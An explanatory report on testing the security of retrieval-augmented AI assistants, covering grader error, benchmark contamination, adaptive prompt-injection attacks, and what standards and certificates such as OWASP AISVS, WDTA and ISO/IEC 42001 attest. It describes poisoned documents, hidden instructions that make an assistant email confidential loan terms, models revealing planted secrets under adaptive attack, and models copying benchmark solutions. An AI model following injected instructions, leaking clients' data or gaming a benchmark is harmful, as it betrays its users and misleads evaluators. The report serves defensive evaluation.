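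The assumed error rates are realistic. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on an unrelated task, deciding whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar. A grader with those error rates would turn a true rate of 2% into a measured 4.9%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the limits of this correction. It becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the correction's denominator would be 0.2, and each extra percentage point in the measured rate would add five points to the corrected rate. Using one labelled sample for several models also assumes that the grader makes the same errors on all of them. That assumption failed in the medical privacy benchmark by Guan and colleagues, where the judge overcounted one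 model's leaks and undercounted another's. Each product needs its own labelled sample, or at least a check that an older sample still applies.

Researchers also still use text matching to grade attacks. *GuardRAG*, a defence released in October 2026, counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply. Dahal and Xiong's results show that false alarms from text matching can become more common when a defence is on, so it would be wrong to apply the same correction to results with and without the defence.

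### Questions the model already knows

A benchmark can also lose its value while the tested product stays the same. Its questions are usually public, and developers train later models on public text. A model that has learned the answers no longer needs the documents, so a product with broken search will still score well on a test of ordinary usefulness. Poisoning tests may be affected too, since a model that has learned the right answer is probably harder to mislead than one processing Client B's loan details for the first time.

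In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how many questions from three public datasets GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without any documents. The models answered between 31% and 82% correctly, depending on the model and dataset. The questions are therefore a poor test of retrieval, but the result doesn't show how the models learned the answers. They may have been trained on the benchmark or just on the Wikipedia articles behind it. The experiment also compares models at one point in time, so it doesn't measure how quickly a benchmark goes out of date.

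Their remedy, SeedRG, generates new questions from old ones. It maps the chain of facts needed to answer a question, then replaces each name with an invented one of the same kind throughout the question, answer and supporting text. For example, a question about the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about Mellow Vibes Harmony. SeedRG checks that the chain has kept its structure. It then runs the new question through a model three times without documents, and discards the question if any reply is correct.

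GPT-5 could answer 50% of the original HotpotQA questions without documents, but only 1.4% of the generated ones. According to the abstract, the reduction was at least 78%, which is true of the average across the three models on each dataset, but the reduction for individual models ranged from 67% to 97%. The new questions also revealed larger differences between search methods. With GPT-5, four methods scored between 84% and 87% on the original HotpotQA and between 30% and 47% on the generated version.

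That spread is uncertain because each version has only 74 questions, and the gap between the best and worst method is barely larger than chance could produce. Four fresh generations from another dataset did give stable results, however. The questions also probably did not stay equally hard. Given the correct supporting text, GPT-5 answered 84% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43% of the generated ones. Memory may have helped with the originals, or the rewriting may have left some new questions unclear. A tester who generates questions should have people check that a careful reader can answer them.

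SeedRG measures usefulness, not security, but its method could supply invented facts for poisoning and leakage tests. A simpler precaution for any existing test is to ask every question once without documents and report that score next to the main result. If the model answers half the questions correctly without documents, the reader can discount the main result accordingly.

### The same problem in coding tests

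SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that AI companies used widely to compare models, went out of date in about 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. The audit found material flaws, typically tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of those tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also checked three models for contamination, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce a published solution or details of the task text for some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

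OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that OpenAI's software had flagged. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. RAG security benchmarks have had far less scrutiny, and there is no reason to think they contain fewer errors.

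### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks goes out of date even if no model trains on it. It records what worked against earlier systems, and a developer can adjust a defence until it stops everything on the list. The score can also mislead because a real attacker doesn't have to try the whole list. If 2 of 100 attacks succeed, the score is 2%, but an attacker who discovers those two can keep using them.

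In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The rate exceeded 90% for most of them when attackers adapted to the defence and spent considerable resources.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Defences that had low success rates for fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% for adaptive ones. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

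A test can also mislead if it is too short. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings, revealed all three planted secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all three, so a tester who stopped early might have called it secure. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked replies before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That is good evidence for checks outside the model, but a planted secret is easier to recognise than a paraphrase of Client B's loan terms.

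These experiments covered jailbreaks and hidden instructions, so they don't show how much poisoning or isolation scores would change. The same reasoning applies to any defence that relies on a model's judgement or on detecting unusual text. It applies less to a certified guarantee within its stated limit, or to an access filter that an auditor can read.

An adaptive test that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (October 2026) tested its defence with an adaptive attack that got no useful signal to learn from. The paper didn't report the run as a success, because a failed attack may only show that the attacker was weak, and it limited its claims to fixed attacks. A test report should do the same, and state how much effort the attacker spent and whether the same attacker had beaten the system with its defences off.

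### Secret questions, new attacks and expiry dates

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers could audit the SWE-bench tests because they could read the tasks. Questions are also hard to keep secret when the product is hosted, since running the test sends every question to the vendor. A laboratory could use each batch of generated questions once, keep it private until the results are out, and then publish it for inspection.

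New batches of test questions make results harder to compare over time. Suppose planted documents change 20% of Product A's answers in spring and 26% of Product B's in autumn, when the questions are different. B may be worse, or the autumn questions may be harder. If the laboratory also tests an unchanged reference assistant each time, and the share of its answers that change rises from 30% to 39%, harder questions could explain the whole difference, since both autumn rates are 1.3 times the spring ones. The reference assistant should use an open model that the laboratory stores itself, because a company can withdraw a hosted model, as Google did with PaLM 2.

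Expert attackers find weaknesses that are not on any list, but their results depend on who they are and how long they have. Two teams may measure different attack success rates on the same product, and neither result is easy to reproduce. The laboratory can set the number of hours and save every successful attack for others to replay. Replaying an attack shows whether the vendor has repaired that weakness but gives little information about other weaknesses.

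An expiry date is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't account for when the system actually changes. A twelve-month certificate lasts too long if the vendor changes the model after a week, and it may expire needlessly early for an access filter whose code nobody has touched. It would be better for each test's result to lapse on a date set for that test or at the first change on the retest list, whichever comes first.

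Computing costs are unlikely to determine how often to retest, since a single attack on one dataset of the RAG Security Bench cost about $10 with a small model. People's time costs far more. Labelling 1,000 failed attacks at two minutes each takes 33 hours, and expert attackers are an additional expense. The accounting firm could run automatic tests after every listed change, ask for a newly labelled sample when the model or the grader changes, and expect the vendor to pay for expert attackers once a year and after any major redesign.

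## What current standards and certificates cover

If the accounting firm asks its vendor for a current test result, the vendor may send a certificate or a claim of compliance instead. The value of either depends on whether the document it is based on covers RAG, what that document requires, whether it gives a test method with a pass mark, and who attests the result.

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, released version 1.0 of its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* in 2026. The standard lists 191 security requirements for AI systems. One of its twelve chapters covers memory, embeddings and the vector databases that store and search them.

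The *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024), from the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), covers applications built on language models and has a section on RAG. It gives a requirement, a test method and an expected result for each item. WDTA describes itself as a non-governmental organisation aligned with the framework of the United Nations. The standard's named contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and NIST.

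A guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, dated 17 November 2026, deals with the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems.

Three other documents have a wider scope. OWASP also lists the ten main risks for language-model applications, and the 2026 edition has a category for vector and embedding weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls with separate instructions for different readers, such as *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

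| Document | Does it cover RAG? | What it requires | Test method and pass mark | Who attests the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's AISVS 1.0 | Has a chapter on memory, embeddings and vector databases | 191 requirements at three levels | Checks to pass or fail, with audit steps in a companion wiki | Whoever runs the check; OWASP's overview describes no certificate |
| WDTA's testing standard | By name, in its own section | Tests of prompts, permissions, the vector database and retrieval | A method for each item, but no number to meet in the RAG items | The company's own staff or an outside auditor; no section on certification |
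| ANSSI's RAG guide | By name, in its title | Recommendations on confidentiality, integrity, availability and outside sources | Guidance, with no pass mark announced | No certificate announced |
| OWASP's top ten risks, 2026 | As part of vector and embedding weaknesses | Awareness of the main risks | None | Nobody |
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | As one kind of AI application | Independent assessments at least once a year, among other controls | Auditors check the results of supporting security tests | An independent assessor |
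| ISO/IEC 42001 | As one kind of AI system | A management system for AI | An audit of how the organisation manages AI, not an attack test | A certification body |

### Requirements without a number

OWASP's requirement C9.4.3 is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, and its credentials work like a password.) An auditor can check this by comparing the schedule with the logs, but the requirement sets no maximum interval, so changing credentials once every ten years would satisfy it. WDTA does set a limit for the keys that a program uses to call a model, which must change at least every 180 days.

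Pass-or-fail requirements suit some RAG risks better than others. "Every search passes through the client filter" is a good requirement because an auditor can check it by reading the code. "The assistant resists poisoned documents" is too vague, because every current assistant resists some of them. Products that endorse 4% and 40% of planted falsehoods could both claim to comply.

For each requirement, OWASP's companion wiki lists the attacks the requirement is meant to stop, the audit steps and evidence to collect, and known gaps such as immature tools. This should help two auditors look for the same evidence, but they would still need an agreed pass/fail threshold to reach the same verdict on a poisoning test.

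WDTA's standard shows that it is possible to set numeric limits for AI data. For stored data that a company has anonymised, the risk of re-identifying a person should ideally be between 0.04% and 0.1%, or lower, depending on how sensitive the data are. By the formula for tests without a failure, a tester would need about 3,000 independent, unsuccessful attempts to re-identify someone to support a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, and about 7,500 to support 0.04%. WDTA doesn't give these sample sizes, but they can be calculated from its limits.

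The items on RAG have no such limits. For prompt injection, the tester tries "a wide range" of malicious inputs, and the model is expected to handle them safely and consistently. An auditor who tries ten inputs and sees no failures has met this description, although the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. If another auditor tries 300 inputs and sees one failure, they may have to fail a product that is probably much safer.

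One expected result in WDTA's method can't work as a pass mark because it reads like a report of a successful test. For a chatbot restricted to one subject, the method includes a comparison with a control group, and the expected result is that the chatbot's performance "exceeded expectations" and that its users were highly satisfied.

WDTA warns that public security assessments can give different results for the same model because they use different datasets, and it advises companies to report the age and version of any benchmark they rely on. These details would fit on the results card that Xu and colleagues propose. But a company that follows this advice can still choose the benchmark on which its product does best.

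### Poisoning, hidden instructions and leakage

WDTA states in its list of definitions that vector databases "serve as ground truth" for a language model. It describes comparing the model's answers with the nearest stored texts as an automatic way to detect invented content. This catches content the model makes up, but it helps an attacker once the store contains a false document. If a supplier's invoice in the store gives the wrong VAT deadline and the assistant repeats it, the comparison will find a close match and approve the answer.

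The assumption also affects the tests. The tester checks retrieval by sending the database various questions and judging whether the results are relevant, correct and fast. For the stored data, the tester checks whether cleaning has removed irrelevant, redundant or erroneous entries. This covers a false deadline in principle, but someone has to know the right deadline to notice the error. No item on the vector database or RAG requires the tester to plant a false document and count how often the answers change. WDTA does have a poisoning test, but it is for training data and appears in the part on fine-tuning, the further training of a model for a particular task.

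FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, addresses poisoning of the index more directly. Its first control for vector stores is to check the structure and numerical values of every embedding before it enters the index, to prevent poisoning or corruption. This check should catch damaged or badly malformed embeddings, but it is unlikely to catch the supplier's invoice, whose embedding looks like that of any other invoice. In the RAG Security Bench, a filter that removed unusual embeddings had almost no effect on PoisonedRAG. A vendor could therefore pass an audit of this control and still be vulnerable to the poisoning the control is meant to prevent.

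The WDTA standard covers hidden instructions better than false facts. Its prompt injection test must include both direct attacks, which the user types, and indirect attacks, which someone else injects into the context. A tester could meet this requirement by pasting a malicious document straight into the prompt, as BIPIA does, because the requirement concerns the model's behavior and the method doesn't require the document to enter through the normal upload route. Other parts of the standard deal with output handling and agent permissions, so a thorough tester could combine these tests to follow an instruction from the upload to its effect. Detecting EchoLeak would have required such a test, because the attack had to get past protections both before and after the model.

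For leakage, the tester tries to make the assistant disclose confidential information with carefully worded prompts and jailbreaks. The tester should also review academic studies and public test results, and WDTA advises a company to consider another system if no independent results exist. Published results are a reasonable way to shortlist products but a poor substitute for testing the firm's own store. In LeakDojo, even the choice of attack changed which model looked safest.

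The standard also doesn't set how many questions the attacker may ask or require the tester to report what share of the stored data the attacker extracted. An assistant that withstands 20 questions could satisfy the same requirement as one that withstands 2,000. WDTA also requires companies to clean and anonymise data before they create embeddings, with some allowance for how the data will be used. The accounting firm needs this allowance because its assistant can't name Client A's largest debtor if the names have been removed.

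### Permissions

The permission checks in WDTA's standard are the closest it comes to a RAG test that the accounting firm could use. The tester logs in to the vector database under different roles and checks that each role can reach only its own data. Another item, specific to RAG applications, has the tester read the code, observe the running application with different kinds of user, and try to break in. An isolation test needs much the same combination of methods.

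The RAG item requires the application to fetch the user's attributes, such as role, from the company's identity system in real time, so an assistant that copies user permissions once a night would fail. The labels on the documents could still be out of date, so the tester should change those too.

The application must also take account of the time, the user's location, the device and the network. A company might block sensitive files outside working hours, for example. In the notation used for isolation, the readable part of the store $D_u$ then depends on the circumstances $c$ as well as the user:

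$$y = F(q, R(q, D_{u,c}), P)$$

This gives the tester more to do. If staff at Client B may see payroll files only from the office, the tester has to check a marker in a payroll file both from the office and from elsewhere. Two locations, two kinds of device and two periods of the day already make eight combinations for each user.

The RAG item is less strict about where filtering must happen. It requires the application to filter search results and change responses to leave out unauthorised data. A system could meet that requirement by searching everyone's documents and removing the unauthorised ones afterwards, even though their text would already have passed through other components.

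FINOS is more precise about search. Its third control applies document-level permissions to every query path, including searches by meaning, by meaning combined with keywords, and by attribute filters. These examples don't include following links in a knowledge graph, though text can also reach the answer that way. A vendor that relies only on the examples might not check permissions at each link, even though a strict reading of "every query path" would require it.

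FINOS's *Preserving Source Data Access Controls in AI Systems* describes two ways to preserve source permissions in the store. A company can tag each chunk with its source's permissions and filter by those tags, or it can keep documents with different permissions in separate databases or indexes. FINOS often prefers tagging if the database supports it robustly, and recommends separation where fine-grained controls are inadequate. If the accounting firm chose separate indexes for Client A and Client B, its accountants would need an assistant that can search both.

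WDTA's most practical method is in its section on interfaces that an application offers to other companies. The developer lists every permitted and forbidden action in a machine-readable table, which automatic tests use as input. When a test fails, it must report which rule was broken. At the accounting firm, there might be three groups of users (accountants, staff at Client A and staff at Client B), two clients' files and three actions (read, upload and delete), which makes 18 combinations. If the accountants may do everything, and the clients' staff may only read and upload their own files, ten combinations are permitted and eight are forbidden. Software could test all 18 after every update.

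Such a table can miss routes that don't look like a request for a file. WDTA covers one such route, the prompt templates that many assistants offer as shortcuts. If an assistant has a "Summarise this client's file" button, the tester has to check that somebody at Client A can't use it with Client B's name.

Caches and memory get less attention. The cache test measures how often the system can reuse a stored answer, how much time this saves, and whether the stored data stay intact. A cache shared by both clients can usually reuse more answers than two separate caches, so it may score better even though it could send Client A's answer to Client B. For memory, WDTA's method includes checking that the agent accurately recalls earlier conversations, but not that it keeps one user's conversations out of another's.

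An early draft of a different verification standard for language-model applications does include that check. Its chapter *V4. Model Memory and Storage* requires that conversational memory not mix up different users' prompts, and that nobody be able to retrieve other users' data from long-term storage or insert false records for them. Both requirements apply at all three of the draft's levels. They correspond closely to isolation and poisoning, and they are stricter than a numerical limit because a single leak violates them.

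The 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten supports putting permission rules in code. According to SC Media, it advises developers to assume that users could discover the operator's hidden instructions, and not to rely on them alone to control access. Giving an assistant access to two clients' files and merely telling it to keep them apart would go against this advice.

A firm that relies on AISVS for isolation also needs OWASP's older standard for web applications. OWASP's *Preface* explains that AISVS leaves out general application security, such as the management of login sessions, because the older standard already covers it. If a login fault gives somebody at Client A the session of somebody at Client B, the client filter will work as designed but return Client B's documents to the wrong person. The vendor could meet every requirement in AISVS and still have this fault, so the contract should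 name both standards. Ammann and colleagues' framework for RAG similarly combines RAG-specific measures with general security guidelines and industry standards.

### A guide for RAG

ANSSI, a national agency, addresses RAG security in its guide. The guide covers the risks of using outside sources of information, in particular how a system accesses, selects and uses them. These sources would include the tax websites that the accounting firm's assistant consults. ANSSI also warns that researchers have published attacks on the components of RAG systems and that attackers have already used some of these attacks.

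A national agency's recommendation can be very influential because buyers can cite it in tenders, and vendors that ignore it may have to explain why. But following a recommendation isn't the same as passing a test, and a vendor's claim to follow one is unverified unless someone else checks it.

ANSSI's earlier guide for generative AI in general, published on 29 April 2024, may leave the reader a lot of work. The English translation, *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System*, provides the recommendations "as is", ties them to the threats known at the time, and doesn't guarantee that they suit a particular system. A company's own administrators or security managers should validate them first. A French working group later wrote Campus Cyber's *Guide implémentation Sécurité IA* to turn the 2024 recommendations into concrete measures and methods. That guide leaves out AI agents, so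 it would not cover the accounting firm's assistant once the assistant could send emails by itself.

Brazil's government portal, gov.br, also has a guide to implementing RAG systems in the public sector, *Implementação de sistemas de IA com RAG*, with chapters on how indexing and retrieval work. The guide may help an agency build a system, but it isn't meant to test the system's security.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

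Graphwise (2026), which sells a RAG product based on a knowledge graph, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on 9 June. It said the certification reinforced its commitment to responsible AI management "for its Graph RAG solution", which a reader could easily take to mean that someone had tested the product.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor might check that the company keeps a list of risks, has put somebody in charge of each, and acts when a test goes badly. If poisoning is on the list, the auditor may want to see what the company has done about it, but doesn't have to attack the product. A company could discover through its routines that planted documents change 30% of its product's answers, record this properly, and keep its certificate while it works on the problem.

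Graphwise mentions no attack test in the announcement and doesn't name the body that issued the certificate. It describes three product features, each relevant to a security question that the certificate leaves open.

Graphwise claims that every answer rests on the customer's own verified data, and that this virtually eliminates the risk of misinformation. Whether it does depends on who verified the data. If a false invoice gets into the store, an assistant that sticks closely to its documents will repeat the invoice's false deadline.

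The second is multi-hop reasoning, in which the system follows relationships from one item to another. Thornton's tests showed that this can leak documents between organisations unless the system checks permissions at each link, so a buyer would have to ask whether Graphwise's product makes those checks.

The third is that every answer comes with citations and a record of how the system arrived at it. This should help the accounting firm trace a wrong answer to the planted document. But a citation can reveal that a document exists, so the permission check has to cover citations too.

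None of this is evidence that Graphwise's product is insecure. The certificate may also help a buyer, because a good management system should make the vendor notice when the model changes and test it again. A test result alone goes out of date after such a change. WDTA recommends outside audits of governance and procedures when a company uses third-party components that it can't fully test. This would apply to the accounting firm if it bought a hosted assistant and could only upload files and ask questions.

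The firm should treat the certificate as evidence about the vendor and ask for separate evidence about the product. It can also ask which parts of the company the certificate covers, who issued it, whether the list of risks includes poisoned documents and leaks between customers, and what the last test for each of those risks found. A vendor with a working management system should be able to answer the last question quickly.

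Beard makes the same distinction in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, arguing that "governance documentation alone does not prove that AI controls work". He recommends AISVS as the technical check and lists RAG systems among those that companies should examine first. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security services, so he has an interest in companies buying more checks. But OWASP also describes AISVS as the technical complement to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework for managing AI risk, which supports his main point.

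### Yearly audits and what they test

The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix requires independent assessments at least once a year. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* add that a vendor should have one after significant changes and update the criteria as threats and standards evolve. This approach is better than a fixed expiry date alone.

The word "significant" is open to interpretation. A new language model probably counts, but a vendor might consider a new chunk size too minor to mention, even though it can determine whether a poisoned document survives preprocessing. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, the auditor checks that such changes lead to new or updated assessments "or scope updates". This could be read to mean that a vendor can respond to a change by adding it to the scope of the next assessment.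 The firm's contract should therefore list the changes that require a new test and set a deadline for it.

The auditor also verifies the results of supporting tests for functionality, performance and security. A security test could be 400 questions about planted falsehoods or a scan for outdated software. Both are legitimate, but only the first would provide any evidence about the firm's 5% clause. The firm can't tell which test was run from the name of the matrix on an audit report.

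The guidelines do deal well with the difference between a product and its deployment. Besides the vendor's assessment, customers must audit their own use of AI, or commission an audit, covering their internal settings and the risks from suppliers. That audit would be the natural place for the accounting firm to test its permission labels.

The Cloud Security Alliance has proposed four more controls, according to the security site DCOD. They cover prompt injection, model inversion, federated learning (training one model on data that stay in several places) and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The prompt injection control would matter directly to a RAG system. DCOD describes model inversion as reconstructing a model's training data from its outputs. Extracting text from a document store is a different problem, so a vendor could protect well against model inversion and still let somebody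 copy 300 of the firm's chunks.

### Other names a vendor may mention

Vendors could also cite documents that the table doesn't list. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a baseline for AI cybersecurity, EN 304 223, and ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems. NIST has worked on overlays that adapt its general security controls to AI. HITRUST, AIUC-1 and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI may appear on certificates or audit reports. The same four questions apply to all of them, and the third is the most revealing. If an assessor attacked the product, the vendor can show the buyer a record of the attacks, the number of attempts and the failures.

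A law can also require security without supplying a test. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Someone has to define "appropriate", usually in a technical standard. It might mean, for example, that planted documents change no more than 1% of answers in a hospital and 5% in an accounting firm. Graphwise links its certificate to the Act's rules on data governance, but that is the company's own claim, not a regulator's finding that the product complies.

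### Using the documents in a contract

AISVS is the easiest of these documents to write into a contract because each requirement has its own identifier. OWASP recommends putting the version first, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, since the numbers may change between editions. OWASP locks each edition after release and is preparing version 1.01 separately, so a contract that names version 1.0 will keep its meaning.

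The firm would also have to choose a level. Level 1 is a minimum for every AI system. Level 2 is for production systems, systems that customers use and systems that process personal data, and the firm's assistant fits all three descriptions. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, attractive targets and regulated industries. Accounting is a regulated profession in many countries, so one assessor might choose Level 2 and another Level 3. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. That seems a sensible starting point for the firm, with individual Level 3 requirements added where clients' files are especially sensitive.

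The contract shouldn't allow the vendor to report compliance as a percentage. If all 191 requirements applied and the vendor met 190, it could advertise 99.5% compliance even if the missing one was the requirement that keeps the two clients' documents apart. The firm should ask for a list of every requirement the product failed or the assessor considered irrelevant, with the reason for each.

None of this replaces the attack tests, so the firm would have to add its own limits. It could require the vendor to meet AISVS 1.0 at Level 2, confirmed by an assessor the firm has approved, and to meet OWASP's standard for web applications. A second clause could set the poisoning test at 400 questions and allow no more than 11 endorsed falsehoods, and a third could require that no marker from one client appears in an answer to the other. The firm can take the first clause from published documents but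 has to write the other two itself, and another accounting firm with the same vendor may choose different numbers.

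## Who would have to agree, and what stands in the way

For two accounting firms to use the same clauses, somebody would have to set the number of attacks and the limit for both. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about the security of AI agents, and more than 930 organisations and individuals replied, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The replies concern agents in general, so applying them to RAG takes some inference. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters also wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

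### What each party would gain or lose

The incentives in this table are inferences from each party's place in the market, not positions the parties have stated.

| Party | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Comparable evidence that a new model resists hidden instructions better | Blame for failures that a product's search or permissions caused |
| Sellers of RAG products and vector databases | One test instead of a different questionnaire from every customer | A published result that may be worse than a rival's |
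| Deploying organisations | Products they can compare and wording for contracts | Higher prices, and responsibility for their own permission labels |
| Auditors | Repeat business | Liability for passing a product that later leaks |
| Insurers | A way to price the risk | Money, if they rely on a bad test |
| Regulators | A measurable meaning for "appropriate" security | Credibility, if the test goes out of date |
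| Researchers | Results that others can compare | Time spent maintaining a shared harness instead of publishing new attacks |

Anthropic (2026) told NIST that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. In its view, companies in regulated sectors can't make informed decisions about risk until they have standard methods for testing their own uses against threats such as prompt injection.

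Two groups that represent such companies, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked for looser guidance that is voluntary and technology-neutral, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). The security chief of Peloton, an exercise-equipment company, wants very clear standards that remove legal uncertainty and let vendors compete on equal terms. His statement is an endorsement printed in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from another OWASP project, so it is weak evidence of how common his view is.

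Among auditors, Beard writes that yearly checks are under pressure because AI systems change continuously. This is plausible, though more frequent checks would also bring his employer more work. The evidence on insurers is thin. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) claims that insurers increasingly use evaluation results in underwriting, but The Box Commons isn't an insurer.

The party that pays for a test often isn't the one that benefits. Suppose a leak would cost the accounting firm €2 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Testing and repairs that halved that chance would save the firm an average of €10,000 a year. A vendor with 200 such customers would save them €2 million a year in total, but it would gain only if customers paid more for a safer product, and they can't tell which product is safer without comparable results.

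In the same submission, Anthropic says that market incentives are broadly aligned with better security, because large and regulated customers demand guarantees, and that the incentives around agents' tools reward companies that ship fast and connect broadly. Both can be true, because a large bank can insist on evidence before it buys, while a small accounting firm mostly has to accept the product as it is.

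### Who is responsible for a leak

Suppose a planted invoice makes the assistant email Client B's loan terms to a stranger. The model's developer, the vendor and the firm can each blame the other two, because the model followed the invoice's instructions, the vendor's search put the invoice and the loan agreement in the same prompt, and the firm had allowed the assistant to send email.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has settled the question of responsibility in its own favour by assigning the prevention of prompt injection to its customers. *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for its model-hosting service Bedrock, compares the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into input such as a web form. The cloud provider secures the database, and the customer has to write safe queries. AWS's *Data protection* also makes customers responsible for controlling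 their content and for their security settings.

The comparison with SQL injection understates the provider's responsibility. A database lets developers send commands and data separately, so a careful customer can prevent SQL injection. According to Anthropic, an agent can't reliably distinguish a tool's legitimate output from instructions hidden in it. The customer can limit the damage from this weakness but can't fix it.

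The OWASP AI Exchange advises companies to record an owner for each component, because one product may combine a hosted model, a self-hosted classifier and an adapted embedding model. Where a company can't apply a control itself, it should require its supplier to do so and check the evidence. This works well for a client filter, because the vendor owns the code and the firm owns the labels.

It works less well for attack success rates, because separate results from two suppliers don't give the rate for the whole product. Suppose a tester uses two planted texts equally often:

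| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search retrieves it | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The model follows it once retrieved | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| The attack succeeds | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The search vendor and the model developer each report 50%. Multiplying the two figures gives 25%, nearly three times the true rate. If Text 1 had scored 90% on both and Text 2 had scored 10% on both, the averages would still be 50%, but the true rate would be 41%. Somebody therefore has to test the assembled product. The vendor is the natural choice because it picks the model and can change the search.

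Anthropic also warns against concentrating on the model. It divides an agent into the model, its tools, the software that runs it and the environment that limits what it can reach. Most security evaluation covers the model, but the software and environment determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. Anthropic considers models easier to evaluate in a standard way than products, but a standards body that started with models would leave out much of what determines how bad a leak is.

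### Documents that testers cannot share

The accounting firm owes its clients confidentiality, so it can't publish its document store for others to test. Researchers also have few private documents to work with, which is probably why they keep reusing one collection. Qi and colleagues' extraction benchmark, LeakDojo, Thornton's isolation tests and at least one study of differential privacy all use emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Thornton's results showed that the choice of collection can matter a great deal.

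One way around this is to standardise the method and keep the documents private. An assessor could bring invented letters containing secret markers, have the firm load them into its own system, and take away only the counts. These might show, for example, that the system endorsed falsehoods 9 times in 400 questions and that no markers appeared in the wrong client's answers. This would fit Anthropic's request for standard methods that companies can apply to their own uses.

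Outsiders could then repeat the method but not reproduce the result, so they would have to trust the assessor. The assessor would have to check that the firm hadn't substituted a stripped-down copy of its system. Asking the system a few questions about old documents that the firm uses every day would help, and the answers could stay on the firm's premises.

### The cost of testing again

Even an unchanged product has to be tested more than once. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of model developers, notes that the models behind agents are often non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Researchers at Princeton University made more than 500 benchmark runs to measure the reliability of 14 models, about 36 per model, and still call their findings preliminary. The tests also need upkeep. NIST concluded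 from its experiments with hidden instructions that shared evaluation frameworks need continuous improvement and that evaluations have to adapt to new systems.

Suppose a full product test costs €30,000, including expert attackers and people to label answers, and a vendor makes six major changes a year. Testing after each change costs €180,000 a year, which is €900 per customer for a vendor with 200 customers but €36,000 for a vendor with five. At these prices, a compulsory certificate would drive small vendors out, however secure their products were. If four of the six changes needed only cheap automatic tests, the small vendor would still pay about €12,000 per customer.

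### Standards take years

The latest major revision of the payment card security standard took from 2018 to 2022, according to Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance*. If a benchmark were chosen at the start of such a revision and lasted only as long as SWE-bench Verified, it would be obsolete before the revision was half finished.

NIST moved quickly by comparison. It asked for comments on AI agents in January 2026, closed the consultation in March and had published a summary by May, but that summary contains opinions, not a test. US policy also leaves a test until later. MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wanted NIST to develop AI standards and measurements first and consider standardising evaluations later.

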